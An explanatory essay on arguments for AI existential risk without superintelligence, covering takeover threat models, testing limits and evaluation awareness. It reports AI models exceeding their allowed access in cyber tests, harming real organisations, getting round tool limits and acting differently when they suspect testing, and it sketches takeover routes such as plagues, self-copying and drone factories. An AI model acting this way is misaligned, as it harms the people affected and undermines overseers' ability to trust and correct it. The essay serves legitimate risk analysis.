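# Arguments for AI existential risk that do not rely on superintelligence

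## What the argument says and how it arose

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI will cause human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The best-known argument for taking this risk seriously assumes a machine vastly more intelligent than humanity, but a more modest argument assumes only AI of roughly human ability. The modest argument rests on four claims: capable AI systems are hard to predict, their development is unlikely to stop, an intelligent system need not share human values, and competition reduces the effort developers put into safety. AI researchers and philosophers have developed this argument piecemeal since about 2015, at first mainly in response to people who found the superintelligence argument far-fetched and concluded that there was little to worry about.

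*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) traces the worry that machines could take control back to Samuel Butler and Alan Turing. Butler, a novelist, wrote in 1863 that machines might one day hold supremacy over the world. Turing, a computing pioneer, told the public in 1951 to expect that intelligent machines would eventually take control.

### Terms

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. Scholars disagree about exactly what the term covers, but Vold and Harris note that most include extinction and few limit the term to it. A war that killed a large part of the world's population would be a global catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild and choose their own course.

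Human-level AI is AI that can do roughly the intellectual work a skilled person can do from a computer, perhaps better in some fields and worse in others. Superintelligence is AI vastly more capable than humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI, which builds better AI still. People often conflate superintelligence with an intelligence explosion because the explosion is the most commonly proposed route to it. But ordinary research might reach superintelligence slowly, without an explosion, and an explosion might stop well short of superintelligence.

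An AI system is misaligned when it has goals or dispositions that its developers or users did not intend. Vold and Harris borrow a textbook example in which a vacuum robot, scored on how much dirt it cleans up, learns to dump the dirt out and clean it up again. The example involves no malice or consciousness, and the larger argument doesn't require them.

### The standard argument and the dispute over growth

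In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good observed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. A machine better than people at every intellectual activity would therefore be better at designing machines, and could build a successor better than itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky later used this as the first step in an argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. In their argument, self-improving AI becomes superintelligent so quickly that rivals cannot keep up, and one system gains a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's term for a lead large enough for complete world domination. What happens next depends on that system's goals. According to the orthogonality thesis, almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, power, resources and survival help with most goals, so agents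 with many different goals will seek them. A dominant system with a goal nobody intended would then have both a reason to take the resources that humans live on and the means to do it.

Vold and Harris set out the argument as numbered premises and conclude only that it is possible to build AI systems that threaten humanity's existence. They regard the probability as very low. Showing that it is likely takes further argument, and much of the controversy is about how quickly AI capabilities would rise.

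The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, attacks the argument at that point, disputing the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to rise a thousandfold, and even intelligence that doubled every two years would take twenty. Most versions of the explosion therefore assume growth faster than exponential. In Bostrom's model, the rate at which intelligence improves equals the design effort divided by "recalcitrance", the effort needed for each further unit of improvement. If effort rises in proportion to the system's intelligence, *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, then d*I*/d*t* = *kI*, which is ordinary exponential growth. Bostrom supposes that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*, so that d*I*/d*t* = *kI*². The solution reaches infinity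 in a finite time, which is eighteen months on Bostrom's figures.

The model thus assumes that AI gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. Thorstad argues that it will get harder. Bostrom draws support from Moore's law, the long-running doubling of hardware capacity, assuming that roughly constant effort produced it. But economists have found that semiconductor research became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014, and that the industry sustained the doubling by adding labour and capital. Drug research similarly yielded more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s. Progress also faces physical limits, such as heat and the size of atoms, and bottlenecks. If engineers can speed up only nine-tenths of an algorithm's processes, the whole algorithm runs at most ten times faster. Exponential increases in computing power have also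 produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings and in weather prediction. Thorstad adds that people extrapolate fast growth badly, citing a 1960 model that projected an infinite human population by 2026.

These are good reasons to doubt that explosive growth would last across many orders of magnitude. They are weaker reasons to think it could not begin, because diminishing returns slow a feedback loop without necessarily stopping it. A simple model from the economics of research gives the condition for growth to accelerate. Let *A* be the level of AI software, and let its proportional growth rate be *R*^λ × *A*^(−β), where *R* is research input, λ measures how well extra input turns into progress, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Once AI does the research, *R* rises with *A*, and the growth rate varies as *A*^(λ−β). Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1 and slows if it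 is below 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses this ratio and reports that the measured returns to software research may be high enough for runaway growth, though the evidence is inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a threshold of the same form from a model that separates gains in efficiency from gains in capability.

A mathematical singularity, in which capability becomes infinite at a finite date, depends more on how quickly generations follow one another than on how much each one improves. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) proves that a singularity requires infinitely many generations to fit into a finite time while their combined gains grow without limit. A loop with enormous gains per generation will not reach one if the time between generations shrinks slightly too slowly, while a loop with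 tiny, dwindling gains can reach one if that time shrinks slightly faster. Nobody yet has data that could show which kind of loop AI research is, and *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) cautions that gains over a few generations do not imply sustained acceleration.

However, some acceleration is measurable. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR estimated in November 2026 that progress at the AI company Anthropic on clearly defined tasks was 1.9 times its historical rate, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR had no controlled experiment, and the estimated speedup is far below a thousandfold. Still, Thorstad's remark that the falsity of the hypothesis "should be uncontroversial" now looks too confident. The question is open, which is a reason to want an argument about AI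 risk that does not depend on the answer.

### Dangers that remain without an explosion

The machine-learning researcher Viktoriya Krakovna (2015), in *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion*, objected to critics who moved from "an explosion is unlikely" to "there is not much to worry about". She would expect general AI, meaning AI able to perform most tasks humans can, to pose an existential risk even if she knew an explosion to be impossible. Her list has six entries:

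- Researchers, companies and governments have incentives to build the most powerful AI they can, as quickly as they can.
- Advanced systems would tend to preserve themselves and acquire resources whatever their objective.
- Systems find solutions that their designers did not foresee. Her example is a program that evolves circuit designs. Its designers wanted an oscillator, and it produced a makeshift radio that picked up a signal from nearby computers.
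- Common sense and ethics are hard to specify in code.
- A system that understood human values perfectly might still not adopt them, much as humans understand what evolution selected for and eat sugar anyway.
- A system with internet access could copy itself onto thousands of computers, and researchers would be tempted to skip inconvenient containment measures.

Krakovna's version contains nearly all the material of the later argument, but she expected AI to become more capable than the later argument assumes. She called an intelligence explosion "relatively likely", and she expected any physical limits on machine intelligence to lie above human level in many respects. Her argument doesn't require a fast rise in capability, but it still assumes a large one. She thought a slower rise would also be unsafe, because governments and universities might fail to keep up with AI that reached human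 level over months or even years.

Kaj Sotala's *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)* (2016) also lowered the level of ability that the argument requires. (A "hard takeoff" is a very rapid rise to superhuman ability.) Sotala asked which skills an AI would need to overpower humanity, and how good at them it would have to be. If attack is easier than defence in some field, a fairly small edge in that field might be enough. In Sotala's scenario, an AI surpasses human defences in biological warfare but has only moderate skill in logistics and production. It releases plagues, then builds its own infrastructure with drone factories that it bought legally.

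An AI that runs on electricity from human power plants gains nothing by destroying civilisation unless it can rebuild afterwards, although one under immediate threat of destruction might gamble. The skill it needs also depends on its goals, since a system indifferent to people can use crude methods, while one that cares about people now living would have to find subtler ones. Sotala quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier on the advantages of attackers, but Schneier goes on to say that society has mostly won because attackers cannot do enough damage to bring it down. The scenario shows that the requirements for a takeover might be lower than the standard argument assumes, but it does not estimate whether an AI could meet them. Kokotajlo (2019) later made a related argument from historical analogies in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, but afterwards added a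 note that the original argument "made a big mistake".

Alex Mennen (2017) argued in *Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* that AI could gain a decisive advantage over humanity without an intelligence explosion happening first. An explosion starts when AI is sufficiently better than human researchers at building AI, while a decisive advantage requires AI to be sufficiently better than humanity at shaping the world to its ends. Which happens first depends on which tasks machines are good at, and the difficulty of tasks for machines, relative to people, varies a great deal. An AI might even face its own version of the alignment problem and decline to build a more capable successor because the successor might not share its preferences.

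Mennen acknowledged that an AI that had not gone through an intelligence explosion would have a smaller margin over humans and be more likely to fail. Containment would therefore be more useful against it, and people would have more warning. Mennen also thought that several AIs, perhaps many, would probably gain an advantage over humans but not over each other.

One of Mennen's supporting observations is now out of date. In 2017 AI could not do AI research well, so it was natural to suppose that this might be an especially hard task for machines. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that, between March and October, the share of tasks from researchers that its agents completed without human help rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The company cautioned that researchers may have changed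 what they delegated, so the rise does not measure capability alone. Success also varied by kind of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Mennen's general point that AI's abilities are uneven still holds, even within a single profession, but it is now harder to assume that AI will gain power before it gains research skill.

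### Three meanings of "without superintelligence"

Writers who say that their argument does not need superintelligence may be giving up quite different things.

Some arguments, such as Krakovna's, omit only the assumption of an intelligence explosion. In these arguments, AI may still far surpass human ability through ordinary research by people with ordinary incentives to improve it.

In other arguments, no vastly superhuman system exists, at least until after the damage is done, so an AI's power has to come from something other than vastly superior intelligence. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat the danger of power-seeking AI separately from the intelligence explosion and name two such sources of power. The first is numbers, since software is easy to copy. The writer Holden Karnofsky developed this idea into an argument about a population of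 human-level AIs. The second is that people may hand over power because the systems are useful, as when an army gives AI control of its drones. Vold and Harris add that even a narrow system could be dangerous if its domain were critical enough, such as military decision-making.

Some arguments also do without an AI agent that has its own aims. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (Grace and Young, 2024) includes the argument that AI will speed up the invention of other dangerous technologies and widen access to them, so that humans cause the catastrophe. Gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them, does not require a scheming AI either.

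Each successive version of the argument makes assumptions about machines that are easier to accept, but it depends more on assumptions about people and institutions. An objection may therefore defeat one version but not another. For example, Thorstad's case against explosive growth does not show that a large population of human-level AIs would be harmless.

### The four premises and the missing step

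The argument can now be stated as premises, none of which mentions superintelligence or an explosion:

1. Capable AI systems are hard to predict. Their developers cannot say in advance everything that a system will do, especially in situations unlike those in which they trained and tested it.
2. Development of such systems is unlikely to stop, because the rewards for continuing are large and no single actor can call a halt for everyone.
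3. Intelligence does not guarantee human values. A system can be very good at its work and have goals that its makers would reject.
4. Competition reduces safety effort, the time, money and forgone capability that a developer spends on making a system safe.

Each of the four premises rules out a way the danger might be avoided. If developers could predict their systems, they could find a bad goal before release and correct it. If development stopped, people would have only existing systems to deal with and would have time to study them. If intelligence did bring human values, unpredictable systems might still surprise people but would have good aims, and more capable ones would be safer. Without competitive pressure, developers could take as long as the problem required. If all four premises hold, it is reasonable to expect that somebody will eventually release a capable system with unintended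 aims or habits that nobody caught.

That conclusion is about accidents and falls well short of catastrophe. Grace and Young make the same objection to the argument from opaque systems, saying that even if poor understanding makes AI more dangerous, the harms need not be large enough to threaten humanity. Many industries under competitive pressure sell products they don't fully understand, and the results are recalls and lawsuits. An argument for existential risk must also show how the harm could reach everyone and become irreversible.

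In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad commends attempts to argue for AI risk without an intelligence explosion, but lists three problems they face. If powerful AI emerges slowly, rivals have time to compete and humanity has time to react, so it is harder to see how AI would come to dominate. If AI has only mundane powers such as hacking, money and social influence, proponents must explain how these add up to extinction or permanent subjugation. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe. And if the danger is remote, safety work on today's systems may be irrelevant to the systems that matter. By late 2026 the worry about remoteness has eased, because agents already do a good part of the research at a leading company. Proponents still have to explain how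 mundane powers could lead to catastrophe. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's six-premise argument makes the step from gaining power to disempowering humanity a separate premise, and Thorstad criticises the argument on this point.

### Arguing from first principles

People sometimes call this an argument from first principles because it starts from general claims about minds, markets and rivalry: skill and motive are different things, profitable technologies attract investment, and competitors dislike taking on burdens their rivals avoid. It does not start from a forecast of what one technology will do by a given year. An existential catastrophe would be unprecedented, so, as Vold and Harris point out, arguments that something threatens to cause one have to be theoretical, and nobody can estimate the probability from past cases.

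Reasoning of this kind stays relevant as AI changes. Krakovna's list dates from a time when the leading examples of AI played chess and Atari games, and it needs little revision for systems that write software. But such reasoning is vague about the systems people actually build. Bales and colleagues relay an objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that safety depends on the specific goals future systems develop, and that human intentions, training methods and technical limits will constrain those goals. What is true of most possible minds may not be true of the few that companies produce. Similarly, rivalry in general may erode safety, while a particular industry may find customers who insist on it. General principles can indicate where to expect trouble, but judging how much there is requires evidence about particular systems and companies.

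## Why a capable system is hard to predict

A club chess player who faces a grandmaster can confidently predict that the grandmaster will win, but not which moves the grandmaster will make. Anyone who could predict every move could play those moves and would be just as strong. Programmers are in the same position with programs that play better than they do. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) points out that the developers of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, didn't know which move it would make at each turn. They knew only that it would try to win.

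A player who moved at random would also be unpredictable, but everyone would expect that player to lose. A strong player's moves surprise people because they are better than the moves people had thought of, so the result is still predictable. Yampolskiy quotes Yudkowsky on this "weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes". A predictable outcome is reassuring only to someone who wants it. Deep Blue's programmers could be reassured because they had written the goal of winning into the program and wanted it to win, but a club player who expects to lose to a grandmaster is not.

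### Yampolskiy's proof

Yampolskiy turns the chess case into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as intelligent as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so nobody can predict all its decisions, even someone who knows its final goals.

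The proof assumes a system smarter than every human, so it doesn't apply directly to human-level AI, but a narrower version might. If a system is better than its overseers at one activity, such as writing software, they should expect its choices in that activity to surprise them. Even this advantage may be unnecessary. Yampolskiy cites Arbital, a reference site on AI alignment, which suggests that a program less competent than people overall could still surprise them by searching options that people find hard to think about. Krakovna's example of the evolved circuit that turned out to be a radio fits this description, since the program that produced it had no general intelligence.

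People also don't need to be as intelligent as a system to predict its decisions, because they can use tools. Anyone with a second copy of a chess program can predict its next move by running the copy from the same position, without getting any better at chess. AI developers do something similar when they put a model in a trial situation to see what it does. How much they learn depends on how closely the trial matches the real situation and whether the model behaves consistently.

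Safety may not require predicting every decision. Airline passengers don't need to know how the pilot will move the controls, only that the pilot will not crash on purpose and is unlikely to crash by accident. Yampolskiy accepts that people can predict AI statistically, and reports several views on what else might be predictable. Bostrom, for example, expects that economic rationality would make some of the behaviour of competing superintelligent agents predictable. The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld found that some processes are predictable on a larger scale even when there is no shortcut to predicting their fine detail. Yampolskiy concludes that AI can be made safer but not perfectly safe. The same is true of aircraft, so his conclusion is compatible with AI having a very good safety record.

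### What computability theory rules out

Computability theory, the mathematics of what programs can and cannot work out, limits what a developer can prove about a system's future actions. The limits apply even to general claims that don't require listing those actions, such as that none will ever harm anyone.

Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide correctly, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever. To see why, suppose that such a checker existed. Someone could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the answer, looping for ever if the answer is "stops" and stopping if the answer is "runs for ever". The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

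Rice's theorem extends the result to almost any question about what programs do. As Yampolskiy states it, no effective method can decide whether a program will show a particular non-trivial behaviour, meaning one that some programs show and others don't. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will print the word "attack". To find out whether some program *P* stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs *P* with its output switched off and then prints "attack". The new program prints the word if and only if *P* stops, so the checker would solve Turing's problem, which is impossible.

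Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues apply this reasoning to dangerous AI in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). Their program runs *P* and then harms people, so it does harm exactly when *P* stops. A procedure that could always recognise harmful programs would again solve Turing's problem. They conclude that strictly containing a superintelligence would require simulating it, and that this is infeasible in theory and in practice.

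These theorems rule out a single method that gives the right answer for all programs, but they still allow proofs about particular programs. A program that only prints "hello" will obviously stop, and engineers have proved that certain compilers and operating-system kernels meet their specifications. A checker could also be allowed to answer "cannot tell". A developer could then release only the programs that the checker passed, although this would mean discarding some safe ones.

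The theorems apply to simple software as much as to AI. No general method can decide whether an arbitrary spreadsheet macro will run forever, yet offices use spreadsheets every day. Something else must explain why AI is harder to predict than a spreadsheet.

One reason is that a proof needs an exact statement of what it must prove. Compilers have specifications, but nobody has written one for "harms no one". Whether an email harms somebody depends on who reads it and what they do next, so analyzing the program alone could not settle it. The other reason is how developers make these systems.

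### Programs that nobody wrote

Programmers write the rules of conventional software, so if a program misbehaves, they can usually find the lines responsible and change them. Developers train a neural network instead, after choosing a general design, a large body of data and a way of scoring performance. The network starts as a collection of random numbers, often billions, and a training procedure repeatedly adjusts them in whatever direction improves the score. For a language model, the score at first measures how well the model predicts the next piece of text. Later stages reward answers that people or other programs rate highly.

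Language models begin training with nothing resembling a dictionary and finish with a subtle system for representing what words mean, according to a book excerpt in Fortune (2026). The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said of such a system in 2018 that it has a lot of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people". Nobody put in the models' unwanted habits either. Researchers can identify some of what the numbers inside a network represent, but they cannot yet tell from those numbers what it will do in a new situation. Training can also have effects beyond those developers intend. For example, training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can produce bad behaviour in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

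A developer could be better than a system at everything and still be unable to predict it, because no one decided how it would behave. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew its goal because they had written it. Developers of a trained network know less in this respect, because they chose only how to score the network's behavior. A network that scored well in training may have learned any of several habits that happened to score well there.

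Developers therefore rely on testing, and tests cover only a tiny fraction of possible situations. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces has about 10^94 possible inputs that are twenty pieces long, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try. An agent that spends hours reading files and web pages takes in far longer inputs.

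### What a clean test shows

If a model passes 10,000 independent tests for some dangerous behaviour, its developer can say with 95% confidence that its true failure rate is no higher than about 3 in 10,000. A model with failure rate *p* would pass all the tests with probability (1 − *p*)^10,000, which drops to 5% when *p* is about 0.0003. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts this upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* tests without a failure.

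A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce 300,000 failures over a billion uses. The true rate may be much lower, perhaps zero, but the tests cannot show whether it is. To bring the upper limit on the failure rate down to one in a billion, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure. Users can tolerate 300,000 bad recipes, but if a failure could kill many people, the developer needs more assurance than ordinary testing can provide. Competitive pressure may shorten even the testing that is feasible.

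The calculation also holds only if the tests resemble actual use, because failure rates can differ enormously between situations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 481 million records of its Claude models at work. The scan found four cases, or one in 120 million, in which a model had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, and no others as serious. But all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by one outside partner. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. An earlier search, limited to cybersecurity tests in which the company thought internet access was possible, found three of the four cases in about 141,000 records, or one in 47,000.

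Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers an incident in testing by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. It reports that in nine of 43 runs of one cybersecurity exercise, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise's scope and affected real people and organisations.

These figures range from one in 120 million to one in five, though they involve different models, with cyber safeguards switched off, and don't measure a single quantity. An average over all of a developer's records is a poor guide to the rate in the few situations where a serious failure is possible. In AISI's exercise, the model also stayed within scope in the other 34 runs. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a long task can lead to a large one later. This makes running a copy first a less reliable way to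 predict a system, because the copy may act differently in the same situation.

Most surprises have been milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) groups a further set of cases into four kinds: Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, reached data behind a restriction, and got around the limits of one of its own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal and the cases as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents.

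The October cases support a modest form of the premise. The company that trained the model did not intend these actions and learned of them by examining records, and none of them required superhuman ability. The cases also support the less worried view, since the surprises have so far done little damage. They can't show how often such actions happen, because a company can report only what it finds. The first search missed a set of records, which was part of the reason for the September scan.

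Sceptics can fairly reply that unpredictability alone is not a reason to ban a technology, because society already depends on many things it can't predict. Regulators approve medicines after trials on a few thousand people, and doctors discover the rare side effects later. Employers hire people whose conduct nobody can guarantee. However, employees differ from one another, whereas copies of an AI model have the same flaws. If a model responds badly to some rare event, and a million copies encounter it on the same day, they may all respond badly. On the other hand, one correction can repair every copy. Finding problems after release works as long as somebody notices the early failures and they are small enough to recover from.

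### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

Before developers train a model, they can very accurately predict its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text. As they use more computing power, *C*, the loss falls along a smooth curve of roughly the form *L* = *L*₀ + *aC*^(−*b*). Developers estimate the constants by training small models. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast the final loss of GPT-4, then its most capable model, from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power.

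But the loss is an average over a huge number of predictions, so it doesn't show which abilities have improved. A slight fall could come from a slight improvement at everything, or from mastery of one skill, such as arithmetic, that matters in only a few sentences. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected tasks on which smaller models did no better than chance and larger models did far better. They called these abilities emergent and argued that nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from the smaller models.

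Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the way researchers scored the tests. Many tests gave credit only for a completely correct answer. With scoring that gave credit for partly correct answers, the same models often improved smoothly. A task of ten steps, all of which have to be right, shows how this can happen:

| Accuracy on each step | Chance of completing all ten steps |
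|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A model whose accuracy on each step rises from 80% to 95% has made unremarkable progress, but it can go from usually failing a multi-step task to usually completing it. The effect grows with the length of the task. On a task of a hundred steps, 95% accuracy per step gives a success rate below 1%, and 99% gives 37%.

Schaeffer's reply makes sudden gains much less mysterious. A test score can jump without any sudden change inside the network, and researchers who measure accuracy step by step may see the jump coming. But the consequences of an ability usually depend on completing the whole task. A cyberattack that fails at the ninth of ten steps may do little damage, while a model that usually completes all ten is a serious threat. Anyone who has to prepare for that threat therefore still faces a real jump, and can foresee it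 only if someone has already identified the right task and measured its steps.

Evaluations from 2026 show steady overall progress but surprises in particular abilities. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model completed some tasks that no public model tested by METR had completed, but it sometimes misread subtle instructions. METR still judged the results consistent with progress roughly on trend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

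One ability that did rise sharply is solving maths problems without writing down any working. AISI measures it by how long a strong competition student would need for the hardest problems a model can solve this way. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached about forty minutes, compared with about six for the best of the previously tested models. This matters because overseers read a model's written reasoning to find out what it is doing. In May 2026, AISI had forecast that this oversight would get harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties it depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

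### How well people have forecast AI progress

Many broader forecasts also got the direction right and the speed wrong. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored eighteen months of predictions. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic.

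Some forecasts about AI were far too low. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but the companies passed that by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, the most famous in mathematics, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one in September 2026. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

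Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected no large effect on national output or employment by now. Some people overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described very fast progress towards superintelligence. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, report in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on its measurable predictions for 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. But the scenario underestimated revenue. Todd notes that it gave the leading company $38 billion in annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

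Todd traces part of the error in this record to two mistakes. One was expecting a recent acceleration to fade. The other was treating a rise from 2% to 4% on a test as small, when on the relevant curve it was as large a step as a rise from 10% to 20%. Todd corrected both by the end of 2025 and forecast more accurately afterwards, which suggests that some of the error came from the forecasters rather than from AI being unpredictable. Predicting when an ability will arrive is also different from predicting what a finished system will do with it, but an error about timing can leave people unprepared for what the system does. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) counts unpredictability as something that makes every other AI risk worse, because safety measures fall behind when abilities arrive earlier than experts expect.

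### Forecasting rare behaviour

The best reply to the argument from limited testing is that researchers can get more information out of each test. The rule of three treats a test as pass or fail, but a model can pass narrowly or comfortably. A language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text, so researchers can often estimate how likely a harmful answer was even when the model didn't give one. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) base their method on this probability, which they call a query's elicitation probability. They found that the largest elicitation probability in a set of queries grows predictably as the set gets larger.

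Suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one in 10 million chance of producing a dangerous answer, the worst of 1,000 has a one in a million chance, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 100,000 chance. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10 million queries will have a one in 100 chance. The developer could then expect the dangerous answer to appear in use, even though nobody had yet seen it, and try to fix the problem before release. The researchers tried the method on several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including help with dangerous chemistry and attempts to gain power, and their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as they had tested.

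This is a considerable improvement on counting failures, and it shows that rare behaviour can be predictable even when nobody understands the network. But forecasting a thousand times beyond the tests only takes a developer from 10,000 tests to 10 million uses, and a widely used model may handle billions. The developer also has to specify in advance which behaviour to look for. This is fairly easy for chemical weapons but harder for an action nobody has thought of, although a broad category such as "exceeds its permissions" might catch some of those. Like the simpler calculation, the forecast also assumes that the model receives the same kinds of query in use as in testing and responds to them in the same way.

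### Evaluation awareness

A factory can test a sample of its light bulbs because the bulbs in the sample burn the same way as the rest. Testing a model relies on a similar assumption, that it behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. This has become harder to defend because current models often recognise tests. When a model recognises or suspects that it is being tested, this is called evaluation awareness. If evaluation awareness changes the model's behaviour, more tests of the same kind will not help predict how it behaves in ordinary use.

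AISI's December 2026 findings show how common it now is for AI systems to be aware that they may be being tested. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it might be in an evaluation, according to 凤凰网科技. In another case, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that their systems will always behave as intended.

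A model can consider that it may be in a test and still behave as usual, so the 96% figure does not show that the model acted differently. Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2 provides more direct evidence. Investigators used tools that read a network's internal activity, and a judge model scored how strongly the signs of awareness were connected to what the model did. cheema (2026) reports in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, that the judge found a connection to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier Claude models. But cheema objects that the company gives little or no estimate of how the choices changed. The model's suspicion may have made it behave better or worse.

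In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models on long tasks in which an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use, although one might expect a model to behave better when tested. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it a purpose for the test did, and correct and incorrect purposes shifted its success rate in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real use was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the test.

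On this evidence, safety tests can make a model look more dangerous than it is. That is better than the reverse, but it still makes the tests less reliable for prediction, because a model that guesses differently about a test's purpose could just as well look safer than it is.

Asking the model directly is not a reliable alternative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident from AISI's own testing in simulation. The model frequently concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people its actions would affect were part of the simulation. It also frequently took actions that, when the researchers asked, it said would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies.

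## Why AI development is unlikely to stop

The second premise is that developers will build capable AI even if it is hard to predict and an accident with it could be severe. This is because the company with the best model earns much of the revenue and its home country gains economic and military strength, while the harm from a disaster could fall on anybody, including people who never used the product.

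In September 2026, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the same leaked share prospectus, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). OpenAI was reportedly seeking to raise at least $30 billion that week, at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion.

People have humanitarian as well as financial motives for developing AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that he believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Anyone who agrees will expect a pause to result in deaths that AI could have prevented, as well as lost revenue.

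A company that stopped would also gain the world little time. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, quotes Amodei's estimate that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. According to a summary by Fudan University, Anthropic reasoned that a laboratory pausing alone would fall behind its competitors without making anyone much safer. A useful pause would require well-resourced laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions, with effective verification, because one defector could undo it.

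### "Never" and "not in time"

In 2024, the philosopher Leonard Dung argued that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. His second premise is that if people can build AI capable of disempowering humanity, incentives and failures of coordination will lead somebody to build it. Bostrom's broader technological completion conjecture holds that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops.

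The conjecture is hard to refute because a technology that nobody has built yet may still be built later. It would still be true if humanity delayed human-level AI by two centuries, so it is little help in predicting the next few decades.

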